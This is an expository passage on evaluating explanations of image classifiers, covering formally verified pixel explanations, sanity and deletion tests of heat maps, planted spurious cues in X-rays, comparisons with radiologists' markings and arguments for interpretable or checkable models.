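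These ranges are conservative, and in larger networks they often overlap even when no real input would change the label. The solver then picks a unit whose sum could be negative or positive and treats the two cases separately, which narrows the ranges in each. Each further split can double the number of cases. Meanwhile, the solver looks for a counterexample, an actual altered image that gets a different label.

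A check can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. VeriX's successor, VeriX+, keeps a pixel fixed after a timeout, as if the solver had found a counterexample. The guarantee for the freed pixels still holds, but some pixels may be in the explanation only because the solver ran out of time. The proofs may also not be arithmetically exact. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that even solvers designed to settle every question often work with numerical tolerances.

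### Traffic signs and a taxiing aircraft

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, compared VeriX with VeriX+. VeriX+ uses computed ranges to choose the order in which it tests pixels, which tends to free more of them. It also tests pixels in batches, splitting a batch in half when the check fails. The test images were 32 by 32 pixels and showed the ten most frequent types of traffic sign in a German collection. One network, with two hidden layers of only ten units each, classified 85.9% of signs correctly. The other, a small convolutional network, classified 90.3% correctly. The limit on pixel changes was 1%, and the averages exclude images for which no pixel had to stay fixed.

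| Task and network | VeriX: pixels kept | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| Taxiing, transformer | 150 | 749 s | 91 | 378 s |

VeriX kept more than half of the 1,024 pixels in a sign, and VeriX+ kept about a third. For one 30 mph sign, VeriX+ needed 117 pixels, nearly all in the central area with the number. That selection looks sensible and, unlike a heat map, comes with a proof that those pixels are enough. Bassan and colleagues checked the supposedly sufficient pixel sets produced by faster methods without proofs, and found that most were insufficient.

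The taxiing task comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer's *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). They simulated a Cessna 208B moving at 5 metres per second, with a camera on its right wing taking one picture a second. A network estimated the plane's sideways position and heading, and a controller used those estimates to steer. They shrank the pictures to 8 by 16 pixels and used just 32 units in the hidden layers, partly so that a solver could analyse the network. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer, a more recent type of network, to estimate the sideways distance. VeriX+ took a little over six minutes to produce each explanation, during which the simulated Cessna would have rolled 1.9 kilometres and taken nearly 380 more pictures.

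### How far the method scales

The time needed to compute explanations for networks this small has fallen quickly. Boumazouza and colleagues replaced most of the exact checks with cautious ranges that can show many pixels to be unnecessary at once. On the convolutional sign network, their method kept 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ kept 338 in 185 seconds on the same machine. Their method still guarantees that the set of pixels is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

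Another test used a somewhat deeper network, with five convolutional layers, that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs into ten categories such as cats and cars. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. The new method finished every image, with a main search of about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, but its explanations were large. On average, the search alone freed 476 of 1,024 pixels and the full procedure freed 241, so about half to three quarters of each picture stayed in the explanation, even though the test only allowed changes of up to 2 brightness steps in 255.

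*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) seems to use the largest network with published results of this kind. The network has seven layers, 17 million parameters and, more importantly for a solver, about 230,000 units that replace negative sums with zero. On the same kind of photographs, a standard explanation took more than seven hours per image and kept 731 pixels. The solver found no counterexamples, so all of those pixels were kept because of timeouts.

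The remedy was to divide the pixels into three groups: those proved free, those for which the solver found a counterexample, and those it could not settle. Unsettled pixels may also vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The average time fell to 1.8 hours, with counterexamples for an average of 467 pixels and 266 still unsettled. This display is more honest because viewers can distinguish pixels that can alter the answer from those whose effect is unknown. But the averages come from only three images, and the network's developers had trained it to resist small disturbances. Results would probably be worse for an ordinary network of the same size.

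Other researchers have tried to make the problem easier. Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging units that behave alike, then prove an explanation on the smaller network that also holds for the original. They restore units step by step to make the explanation smaller. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* deals with models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each input. These models need far fewer checks, but they suit images poorly because the meaning of a pixel depends on its neighbours.

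In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) use formulas that can relate pixels to one another as explanations, instead of requiring each pixel to be either fixed or free. They report results for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods could not handle. In the three-pixel example, the most general formula would be 4a + b + c > 2.5, which covers every positive image but only restates the model. For a real network, the formulas are large and complex, and people need another program to turn them into a picture.

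These proofs cannot yet be computed for the networks that surgeons and drivers depend on. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from November 2026, reports the same limitation as earlier papers, that solvers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. A full frame of the pituitary video has about 2,000 times as many pixels as a traffic sign in these tests. Shrinking the frame would help, but it would discard detail that an outline may need. As with heat maps for outlines, someone would also have to choose which output to explain. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses optimisation instead of a solver to find small sets of pixels that preserve what a large image network computes. This is feasible at a realistic size, but it does not prove that the result would hold however the remaining pixels changed.

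### What the proof covers

Such a proof holds whether or not the model's answer is correct. The convolutional sign network misread about one sign in ten, and VeriX+ can explain those answers too. In a test on handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues used it to explain both a network's correct answers and its mistakes. For the taxiing system, the proof shows that the estimated distance can't change by more than δ. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing required its own system of this type to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A system whose estimate is consistently two metres off could stay within the δ bound and still fail to meet that requirement.

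The size of an explanation may still help indicate that a network is wrong or that an input is unfamiliar. The digit network needed 177 fixed pixels on average when it was right and 399 when it was wrong. When Wu and colleagues fed photographs and traffic signs to another digit network, the explanations were mostly larger than for digits. A randomly chosen traffic sign has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time. Telling signs from digits is easy, though, so this result is little evidence of whether size would reveal a foggy road or an unusual pituitary. Wu and colleagues offer it as an illustration, not as a competitor to dedicated detectors. They also acknowledge that size is not an agreed measure of an explanation's quality, and suggest evaluations with people next.

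The guarantee is easiest to overrate for weather. Wu and colleagues chose a limit on each pixel's change to mimic natural distortions, but their limit of 1% is very small. If blur mixes a white line at brightness 200 with tarmac at 60, pixels at the edge can shift by 70 steps, or 27% of the scale. Glare and raindrops can do more. Less obviously, the proof also assumes that the pixels in the explanation don't change at all, whereas a passing cloud dims the whole image. In the first three-pixel example, lowering all three pixels by 0.2 gives a score of −0.1 and a different answer, although no pixel has moved by more than the limit of 0.3. This doesn't contradict the proof, which required a to stay at 0.6.

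Solvers can handle some weather-like changes if an engineer specifies them explicitly. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, checked an image classifier that Airbus was developing against noise, brightness, contrast and some combinations of these. The classifier was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. That would be expected if noise can change each pixel separately, because a uniform change in brightness is then one of the many patterns that noise allows. Blur and rain would need their own descriptions, and a proof would be reliable only to the extent that those descriptions were accurate.

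For an engineer, the most practical use may be a narrower check than those VeriX performs. To find out whether a watermark decided a diagnosis, the engineer can let the watermark's pixels take any brightness, fix the rest of the scan and run one check instead of thousands. If the solver proves that the diagnosis stays the same, no pattern of pixels in the watermark's place could have changed it, including patterns that random sampling would miss. If the solver finds a counterexample, the engineer can inspect the altered image, though it may be speckle that no scanner would produce.

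A surgeon or pilot can't wait for either result, but an investigator can if the exact network and the recorded frame are still available. If the network is small enough, a counterexample would show that a slight change to the frame could have changed the output, but not why the output was wrong.

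## Tests of heat maps against known answers

Solvers work only on small networks, but software can draw a heat map for almost any network in seconds. The map is hard to judge because nobody knows what the right one would look like for a given network and image. Researchers have therefore tested heat maps in cases where they know at least one thing about the right map. If they scramble the network's weights, the map should change. If they erase the highest-ranked pixels, the network's output should fall. If they have trained a network to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the map should highlight the tag.

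### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two randomisation tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and redraws the map after each step. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, so a truck may be labelled "cat", and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps cannot be showing how either network connects images with labels.

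The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers had scrambled. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each unit on the way back through the network, which gives a cleaner map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Grad-CAM map to sharpen the latter.

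A comparison with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, suggests why. The detector uses no network or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps, and the methods whose maps most resembled its output responded least to scrambling. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks sensible because the bird is in the photograph, regardless of how the network uses it.

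After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the bird in the Integrated Gradients map. But when they ranked the pixels by their signed values, the ranking lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. Both findings follow from the formula. A black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of 0, so a white digit on a black background shows up as a digit even if the slopes are random. Scrambling changes which parts count for and against the label, and a display that drops the signs hides this change.

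Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure used to compare the maps. By structural similarity (SSIM), a common score for how alike two pictures look, its maps changed about as little after scrambling as those of the two methods that failed. That may only be because coarse, smooth blobs tend to look alike.

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Li and colleagues, 2020) applied the weight test to eight methods. Five failed on a set of images with outlined abnormalities, but only two failed on a set with abnormalities marked with boxes. The methods were the same both times, so the images or the task must have affected the result.

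### Results that depend on the task and the network

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers an explanation for why maps for trained and random networks can look similar. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may well do so too. Two similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method that drew them.

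Researchers built tasks in which a correct heat map for a trained network had to differ from the map for a network with random weights. In one task, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. On tasks like this, its maps were correct and differed between the two networks as clearly as the plain gradient's did.

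Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for understanding it. They object to rejecting a method everywhere because it failed on digits and single-object photographs. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, also interprets a failure as applying to a particular combination of method, network and task. That seems right, but the failure still matters to a developer using that combination. If the map of a chest X-ray looks the same after the network is scrambled, it cannot help anyone find out what that network learned about chest X-rays.

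Test results can depend more on the network than on the heat-map method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the tests to networks that draw labelled boxes around people, cars and other objects. They scrambled the weights of three detectors and scored how the maps changed on a scale with a maximum of 7. All four methods they tried scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, and 5 on SSD, an older one. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5, while the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 because their maps kept a checkerboard pattern whatever the weights were.

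EfficientDet's success is partly explained by the fact that Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient give identical results on it. The two methods differ only at units that replace negative sums with zero, and EfficientDet has none. The scores come from inspecting only 15 detections by eye.

Passing the weight test is little evidence that a heat map explains what the network does. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with its output. Its maps would explain nothing, but they would pass the test because they would change completely each time the weights were scrambled.

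### Removing the highest-ranked pixels

Deletion tests ask more of a map. The engineer erases pixels in the order the map ranks them and watches the output. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. A common score averages the fall over the steps:

score = [(f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L)] / (L + 1)

Here f₀ is the output for the intact image, fₖ is the output after k removals, and L is the number of removals. Researchers average the result over many images.

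Suppose a network gives a scan a tumour score of 0.90, and an engineer divides the scan into three patches: the tumour, a rib and some background. Map 1 ranks them in that order of importance, and map 2 ranks them in reverse. To erase a patch, the engineer fills it first with average grey and then, in a second trial, with black.

| | Outputs after 1, 2 and 3 removals, grey | Score, grey | Outputs after 1, 2 and 3 removals, black | Score, black |
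|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, tumour first | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Map 2, background first | 0.80, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45 |

With grey, the first score is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.45, and map 1 ranks first. With black, map 2 ranks first. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. A black square in the background is unlike anything in the training images, so the output may drop because the picture is now unusual rather than because the background mattered.

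Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that the ranking of heat-map methods can depend on the colour used to replace pixels during testing. They used a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, scored four heat-map methods on 10,000 images and included an edge detector for comparison. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values scored best when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but SHAP scored best when they used random colours.

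They also erased the lowest-ranked pixels first. With a good map, the output should then stay high for longer. This nearly reversed the ranking of methods. The edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was now among the best. It gives low ranks to large plain areas, and replacing a patch of sky with an average colour removes little that the network could use.

A third test changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's value on the map. Its scores correlated only weakly with those from ordinary deletion (0.00 to 0.34 across the four methods), although both tests are meant to measure fidelity.

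The most damaging result for someone looking at a single scan is that tests did not reliably rank the heat-map methods in the same order from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48 with the edge detector included, which was easy to rank, and 0.37 without it. A method with the best average over 10,000 images may therefore produce one of the worst maps for the image a user is looking at.

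These results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that the tests can be unreliable, not that they always are. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) used a test that works in the opposite direction, revealing a chest X-ray piece by piece in the order the map ranks its parts and recording how the prediction recovers. A random mask scored higher (0.683) than Grad-CAM (0.594), but a second version of the test favoured Grad-CAM and similar methods, as did visual inspection.

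One remedy is to erase the pixels each heat map ranks highest from all the training images, then train a new network on them. The new network is used to erased patches, so a large drop in accuracy shows that the erased pixels carried information. But this takes a lot of computing, and it evaluates the heat-map method as a whole, so it cannot show whether the map for a particular patient is right.

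Erasing one region of an image is still a sound test of that region, but only for the fill used to replace it. Problems arise when evaluators combine hundreds of these tests into a single score for a heat map.

### Planting a false cue

The most direct way to know the right answer is to build it into the network by planting a false cue in the training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained a network to sort X-rays of children's hands into five groups by bone age. They pasted the letters "MGH", like a hospital tag, onto every training image in the pre-puberty group. In other versions the false cue was a pair of stripes or a blurred background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

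Next they tested whether the network relied on the cue by adding the cue to images that the network had put in other groups and counting how often its answer switched to pre-puberty. If this happened more than 85% of the time, they classed the network as relying on the cue. They also trained normal networks, whose answers switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the first kind of network processed a tagged image, the heat maps did highlight the tag, but they often did so for normal networks too. For dog photographs, the table gives the structural similarity between the actual map and an ideal one that highlights only the tag. Values above 0.75 count as high.

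| Heat-map method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image. The plain gradient map looked slightly more like the ideal when the network did not use the tag. On hand X-rays the gap was wider for some methods, but a bright tag was still poor evidence that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably handled the blurred background, which has no compact shape to highlight.

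Adebayo and colleagues also considered an engineer who does not suspect a tag and inspects only untagged images. On hand X-rays, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But an engineer normally has no clean network to compare with, and odd-looking maps of untagged hands would not lead anyone to think of a tag. The scenario is a little harsh, since an engineer could find the tagged images by looking in the training set.

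The researchers asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the defective classifier, those who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible false cues. The only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a tool that measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a label, so the user has to think of the tag before testing for it.

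*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation reveals a cue that the user does not know about, and concludes that some explanation methods may be effective. This does not establish whether an engineer would notice the difference.

Someone who suspects that a network uses a tag in the image hardly needs a heat map. Before Adebayo and colleagues could test any explanation, they had to establish which networks used the tag, so they pasted it onto other images and counted the changed answers. A hospital's engineer can run the same test in an afternoon.

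### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Real scans contain no planted cue, so researchers often compare heat maps with the areas experts mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. A separate group of radiologists marked the same images to show how closely experts can be expected to agree. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a brightness threshold.

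They measured agreement in two ways. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest pixel falls inside the reference outline. Intersection over union divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover:

IoU = |A∩B| / |A∪B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than the Dice score, so two outlines with a Dice score of 0.80 have an IoU of only about 0.67. The hit rate and the IoU can disagree. One heat map with an IoU of only 0.078 counted as a hit, while a radiologist's marking with an IoU of 0.682 counted as a miss because the point the radiologist chose lay outside the reference.

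Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heat-map methods, but averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. It was also generally wider for findings that were small, complicated in shape or present in several places. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', perhaps because experts differ on where the hazy area ends.

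These figures count only images in which the network correctly found the condition. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) used the same markings to evaluate a newer network design, but its average IoU also includes false alarms and missed findings. A false alarm has no reference outline, so its IoU is zero, and the two sets of averages are not comparable.

A low score has at least two possible causes, which Saporta and colleagues say are difficult to tell apart. The map may be unfaithful, or it may faithfully show that the network relied on the wrong thing, as in the watermark example. If a network recognised a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, for example, an unfaithful map that always highlighted the lungs could score better than a faithful one.

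The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, show how hard it is to tell whether the network or the heat map is at fault. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network gave the higher score to the X-ray with the device 96.9% of the time. Yet the heat maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.7%. The network may have relied on other signs that a patient is seriously ill. Or it may have used the wires and tubes, and the map was too coarse to follow them. If each cell of a map covers 32 pixels and a wire is 4 pixels wide, highlighting exactly the right row of cells gives an IoU of about 4/32, or 0.125.

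Erasing the device and running the network again would help to show whether the mismatch came from the network or the heat map. If the score barely changed, the network had not needed the device, which would explain the mismatch. If the score fell sharply, the map would be suspect, although the fall could also depend on what replaced the erased area. For hospitals that only want to locate an abnormality, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to outline it or draw a box around it. In their tests, such networks located abnormalities better than all eight heat-map methods and were more repeatable than most of them.

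### Spotting errors at a new hospital

In the most recent large test, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether a sensible-looking map is a sign that the answer is right. They used X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to train a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. They tested both networks on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network.

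Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of 520 findings from Stanford with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, the newer kind of network. Radiologists who located the same findings scored 88.8%. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps also had little in common with those from SHAP or from LIME, which hides random parts of the image and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting outputs. The LIME and SHAP maps agreed with each other much better.

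To measure plausibility without a radiologist, Chapagai and colleagues had software outline the chest in every X-ray. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, the result is 1.5. Heat spread evenly over the image gives 1.

For the convolutional network, the typical value was around 1.6 for both correct and false flags. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct flag had a higher value than a randomly chosen false one 48.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The network's confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold for a flag, was higher for the correct flag 64.6% of the time.

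In Hanoi the maps became somewhat informative, at 61.8%, but remained less so than confidence, at 68.5%. Adding the maps still made a combined error detector worse there. The detector had been tuned at the training hospital to treat heat concentrated in the chest as a slight sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the network was correct. Most of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each site. Across both networks and all sites, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 1.1 percentage points from adding the maps.

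In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. That share was 42.1% among the more confident half of the flags, and 50.3% among the half whose heat maps had the most heat in the chest.

There is a mathematical reason to expect little from Grad-CAM here. Many convolutional networks, including this one, finish by averaging each feature map over all positions and adding up the averages with fixed weights. If M(u) is the Grad-CAM value at position u before negatives are set to zero, scaled by the number of positions N, then

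Σ M(u) = N × (s − b)

where s is the label's score and b is a constant. The map spreads out over the image the same evidence that the score adds up. It is not a second opinion. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a real one.

Both networks passed the weight test. After the researchers scrambled only the final layer, the correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the transformer. The maps depended on what the networks had learned, but that didn't make them useful for catching errors.

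The study reduced each map to one number, and a radiologist might notice something the number misses, such as heat on a collarbone. It also did not test heat-map methods designed for transformers. But it directly tested the common assumption that a wrong answer will come with a strange-looking map, and for these two networks that assumption mostly did not hold.

### A framework for medical devices

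In 2025, four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposed a standard sequence of tests. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, set out four criteria, to be applied in this order:

1. Consistency: similar images should get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: the explanation should agree with what experts mark.
3. Fidelity: the explanation should pass tests such as randomisation and deletion.
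4. Usefulness: it should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

A developer can check the first three on existing images. Usefulness is tested last, and only for explanations that pass the earlier checks, because it requires a study with medical professionals. A scorecard reports the results along with the intended user, the task and the method's known limitations.

Testing plausibility before fidelity saves clinicians' time, but it can discard maps that reveal faults in a model. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a faulty classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by information printed in the background. A faithful map of this classifier would fail on plausibility and be dropped before anyone checked its fidelity, even though an engineer needs to see this map most. For finding faults in a model, it makes more sense to test fidelity first.

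The worked case uses 150 mammograms, half of which contain one lesion. The images were simulated so that the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They trained a detector on lesions with a radius of 7 millimetres and tested it on lesions of 5 millimetres so that it would make some mistakes. They compared two heat-map methods. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the output. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern in the feature maps.

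Both methods produced inconsistent maps, which shifted when the researchers changed the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, although the detector's accuracy stayed stable. In one example they rotated the image by 50 degrees, which is a lot for a test of small variations. Ablation CAM's maps agreed better with the true lesion positions and did better on fidelity.

One example gives reason for caution about the fidelity result. The researchers erased the hottest region and ran the image again. The detector's prediction stayed the same but the map changed a great deal, and the researchers counted this as high fidelity. However, an unchanged prediction after a deletion suggests that the erased region had not mattered much.

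Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness in this case. They also set no pass mark for any criterion and say that developers must define and justify one for each application.

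## Showing the model's reasoning or helping a person check its answer

Fidelity tests are based on the idea that an explanation should show how the model reached its answer. Some researchers think that explanations added to a black-box model will never do this well enough, and that high-stakes decisions therefore need models that people can understand directly. Others think that a doctor deciding about one patient mostly needs help checking whether the answer is right, and that a faithful account of the model may not provide it.

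### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models restricted to a form people can follow, such as a short list of rules. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards mainly because the explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones.

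Even an imitation that closely matches a black box's answers might use different information to reach them. Rudin's example is a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but not from race. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could match the predictions fairly well with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would misunderstand how the black box works.

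This argument is strong against explanations that imitate the model, but weaker against those that describe only one aspect of it. A solver's proof that certain pixels are enough to determine the network's answer is far shorter than the network, yet it is correct. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave out too much. Her example is a photograph of a dog whose heat maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Even a label-specific map, like Grad-CAM's, doesn't show what the network does with the highlighted region.

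Rudin disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her best evidence comes from tabular data. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. She suggests such results may be common because limited data tend to leave many different models about equally accurate, and a large, varied set of models probably includes one that people can read. Her argument is weaker for images, where short rules about individual pixels make no sense and where she accepts that deep learning has major advantages.

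One proposed legal rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In the version in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, which would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions.

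### Prototype networks

For images, Rudin's main example is the prototype network. It starts as an ordinary deep network, and its designers add a layer that compares parts of a new image with prototypes, which are parts of training images that the training procedure picked out as typical of each label. The score for a label is a weighted sum of the similarities:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where sᵢ is the similarity to prototype i and wᵢ is its weight. For a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the display paired the bird's head, throat and feathers with similar parts of other clay-coloured sparrows. With invented similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of 2, 1 and 1, the score would be 3.1, and a viewer could see that the head contributed 1.8 of it. These are the numbers the network actually adds up, so there is no second model to be unfaithful. Rudin reports that such networks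 have been approximately as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

But the similarities come from the network's earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as any others. A viewer can see that the network rates two throats as similar, but not whether it does so because of their colour, their texture or the blur of the photographs. In a medical system, two image patches might match because they came from the same scanner.

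### A tissue map before the diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina in two stages. One deep network turns the scan into a map with 15 classes covering normal tissues, signs of disease and imaging faults. A second deep network uses the map to recommend urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation only. The map shows part of how the system reached its recommendation, and a doctor can compare it with the scan before deciding whether to accept that recommendation.

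To train the first network, people outlined tissues in 877 scans, usually in only about three of a scan's 128 slices. The second was trained on the tissue maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions. On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they had only the scan. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from scan to referral. Its error rate was also 5.5%, so producing a readable map first did not reduce accuracy. *iERM*, a later two-stage system for grading a membrane that grows on the retina, did better than an ordinary classifier.

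On scans from another manufacturer's machine, the system's error rate rose to 46.6%, and the maps contained retinal layers that weren't there. The maps from the system's five copies of the first network also differed strongly from one another. Anyone who knows the retina could have used the maps to see that something was wrong, without knowing how the network worked. After the researchers added 152 outlined scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network, the system got 4 of 116 referrals wrong (3.4%).

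The map is faithful in one important respect, because the scan can affect the referral only through the map. The second network is still a black box, and the map doesn't show why that network recommended "urgent" rather than "semi-urgent". De Fauw and colleagues also warn that a map with one label per pixel may lack information needed for other kinds of diagnosis. They compared the system with experts, but that comparison doesn't show whether experts catch more of its errors when they can see the map.

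### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when a person receives a model's recommendation and makes the final decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They largely set aside how the model works.

Here, an explanation "helps" only if the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. This high standard is justified because, if the model is more accurate than the person, anything that persuades the person to agree with it will improve their results, even an empty explanation. The person could then do just as well by accepting every answer.

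Their main example is a maze. The model outputs whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that answer must either accept it unchecked or solve the maze, but if the model also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

Fok and Weld compare the maze with problems that computer scientists call NP-complete. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. No known method solves every large case quickly, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once. The comparison is a little loose, because a computer solves mazes easily, but the argument depends only on a path being much harder for a person to find than to follow.

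A check can also confirm an answer without being able to refute it. A valid path proves that there is a way out, but if the path shown goes through a wall, there may still be another way out. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit isn't enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

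Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let a user check the model's answer. If a model outputs that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a reliable biography, the user can confirm the answer from the highlighted text. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the rest of the review, which may be scathing.

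On this view, when a person has a single decision to make, it matters more that an explanation helps them check the answer than that it accurately shows the model's reasoning. A model could guess where an exit is and draw a path to it afterwards. The path wouldn't show how the model found the exit, but a person could still use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld also point to studies in which people decided no better with interpretable models than with black boxes explained afterwards, which is a problem for Rudin's position if the purpose is to improve individual decisions.

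### What a checkable explanation could add

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person working alone is right in 85. Suppose also that an explanation exposes 18 of the model's 20 errors and never casts doubt on a correct answer. If the person solves the 18 exposed cases with the usual 85% accuracy and accepts the model's answer in the rest, together they get 80 + 0.85 × 18 = 95.3 cases right on average. The gain is smaller under less favorable assumptions.

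| Explanation and user | Right among accepted answers | Right among cases the person solves | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes 18 errors, no false alarms | 80 | 15.3 | 95.3 |
| Same, but the person solves only half of the exposed cases | 80 | 9 | 89 |
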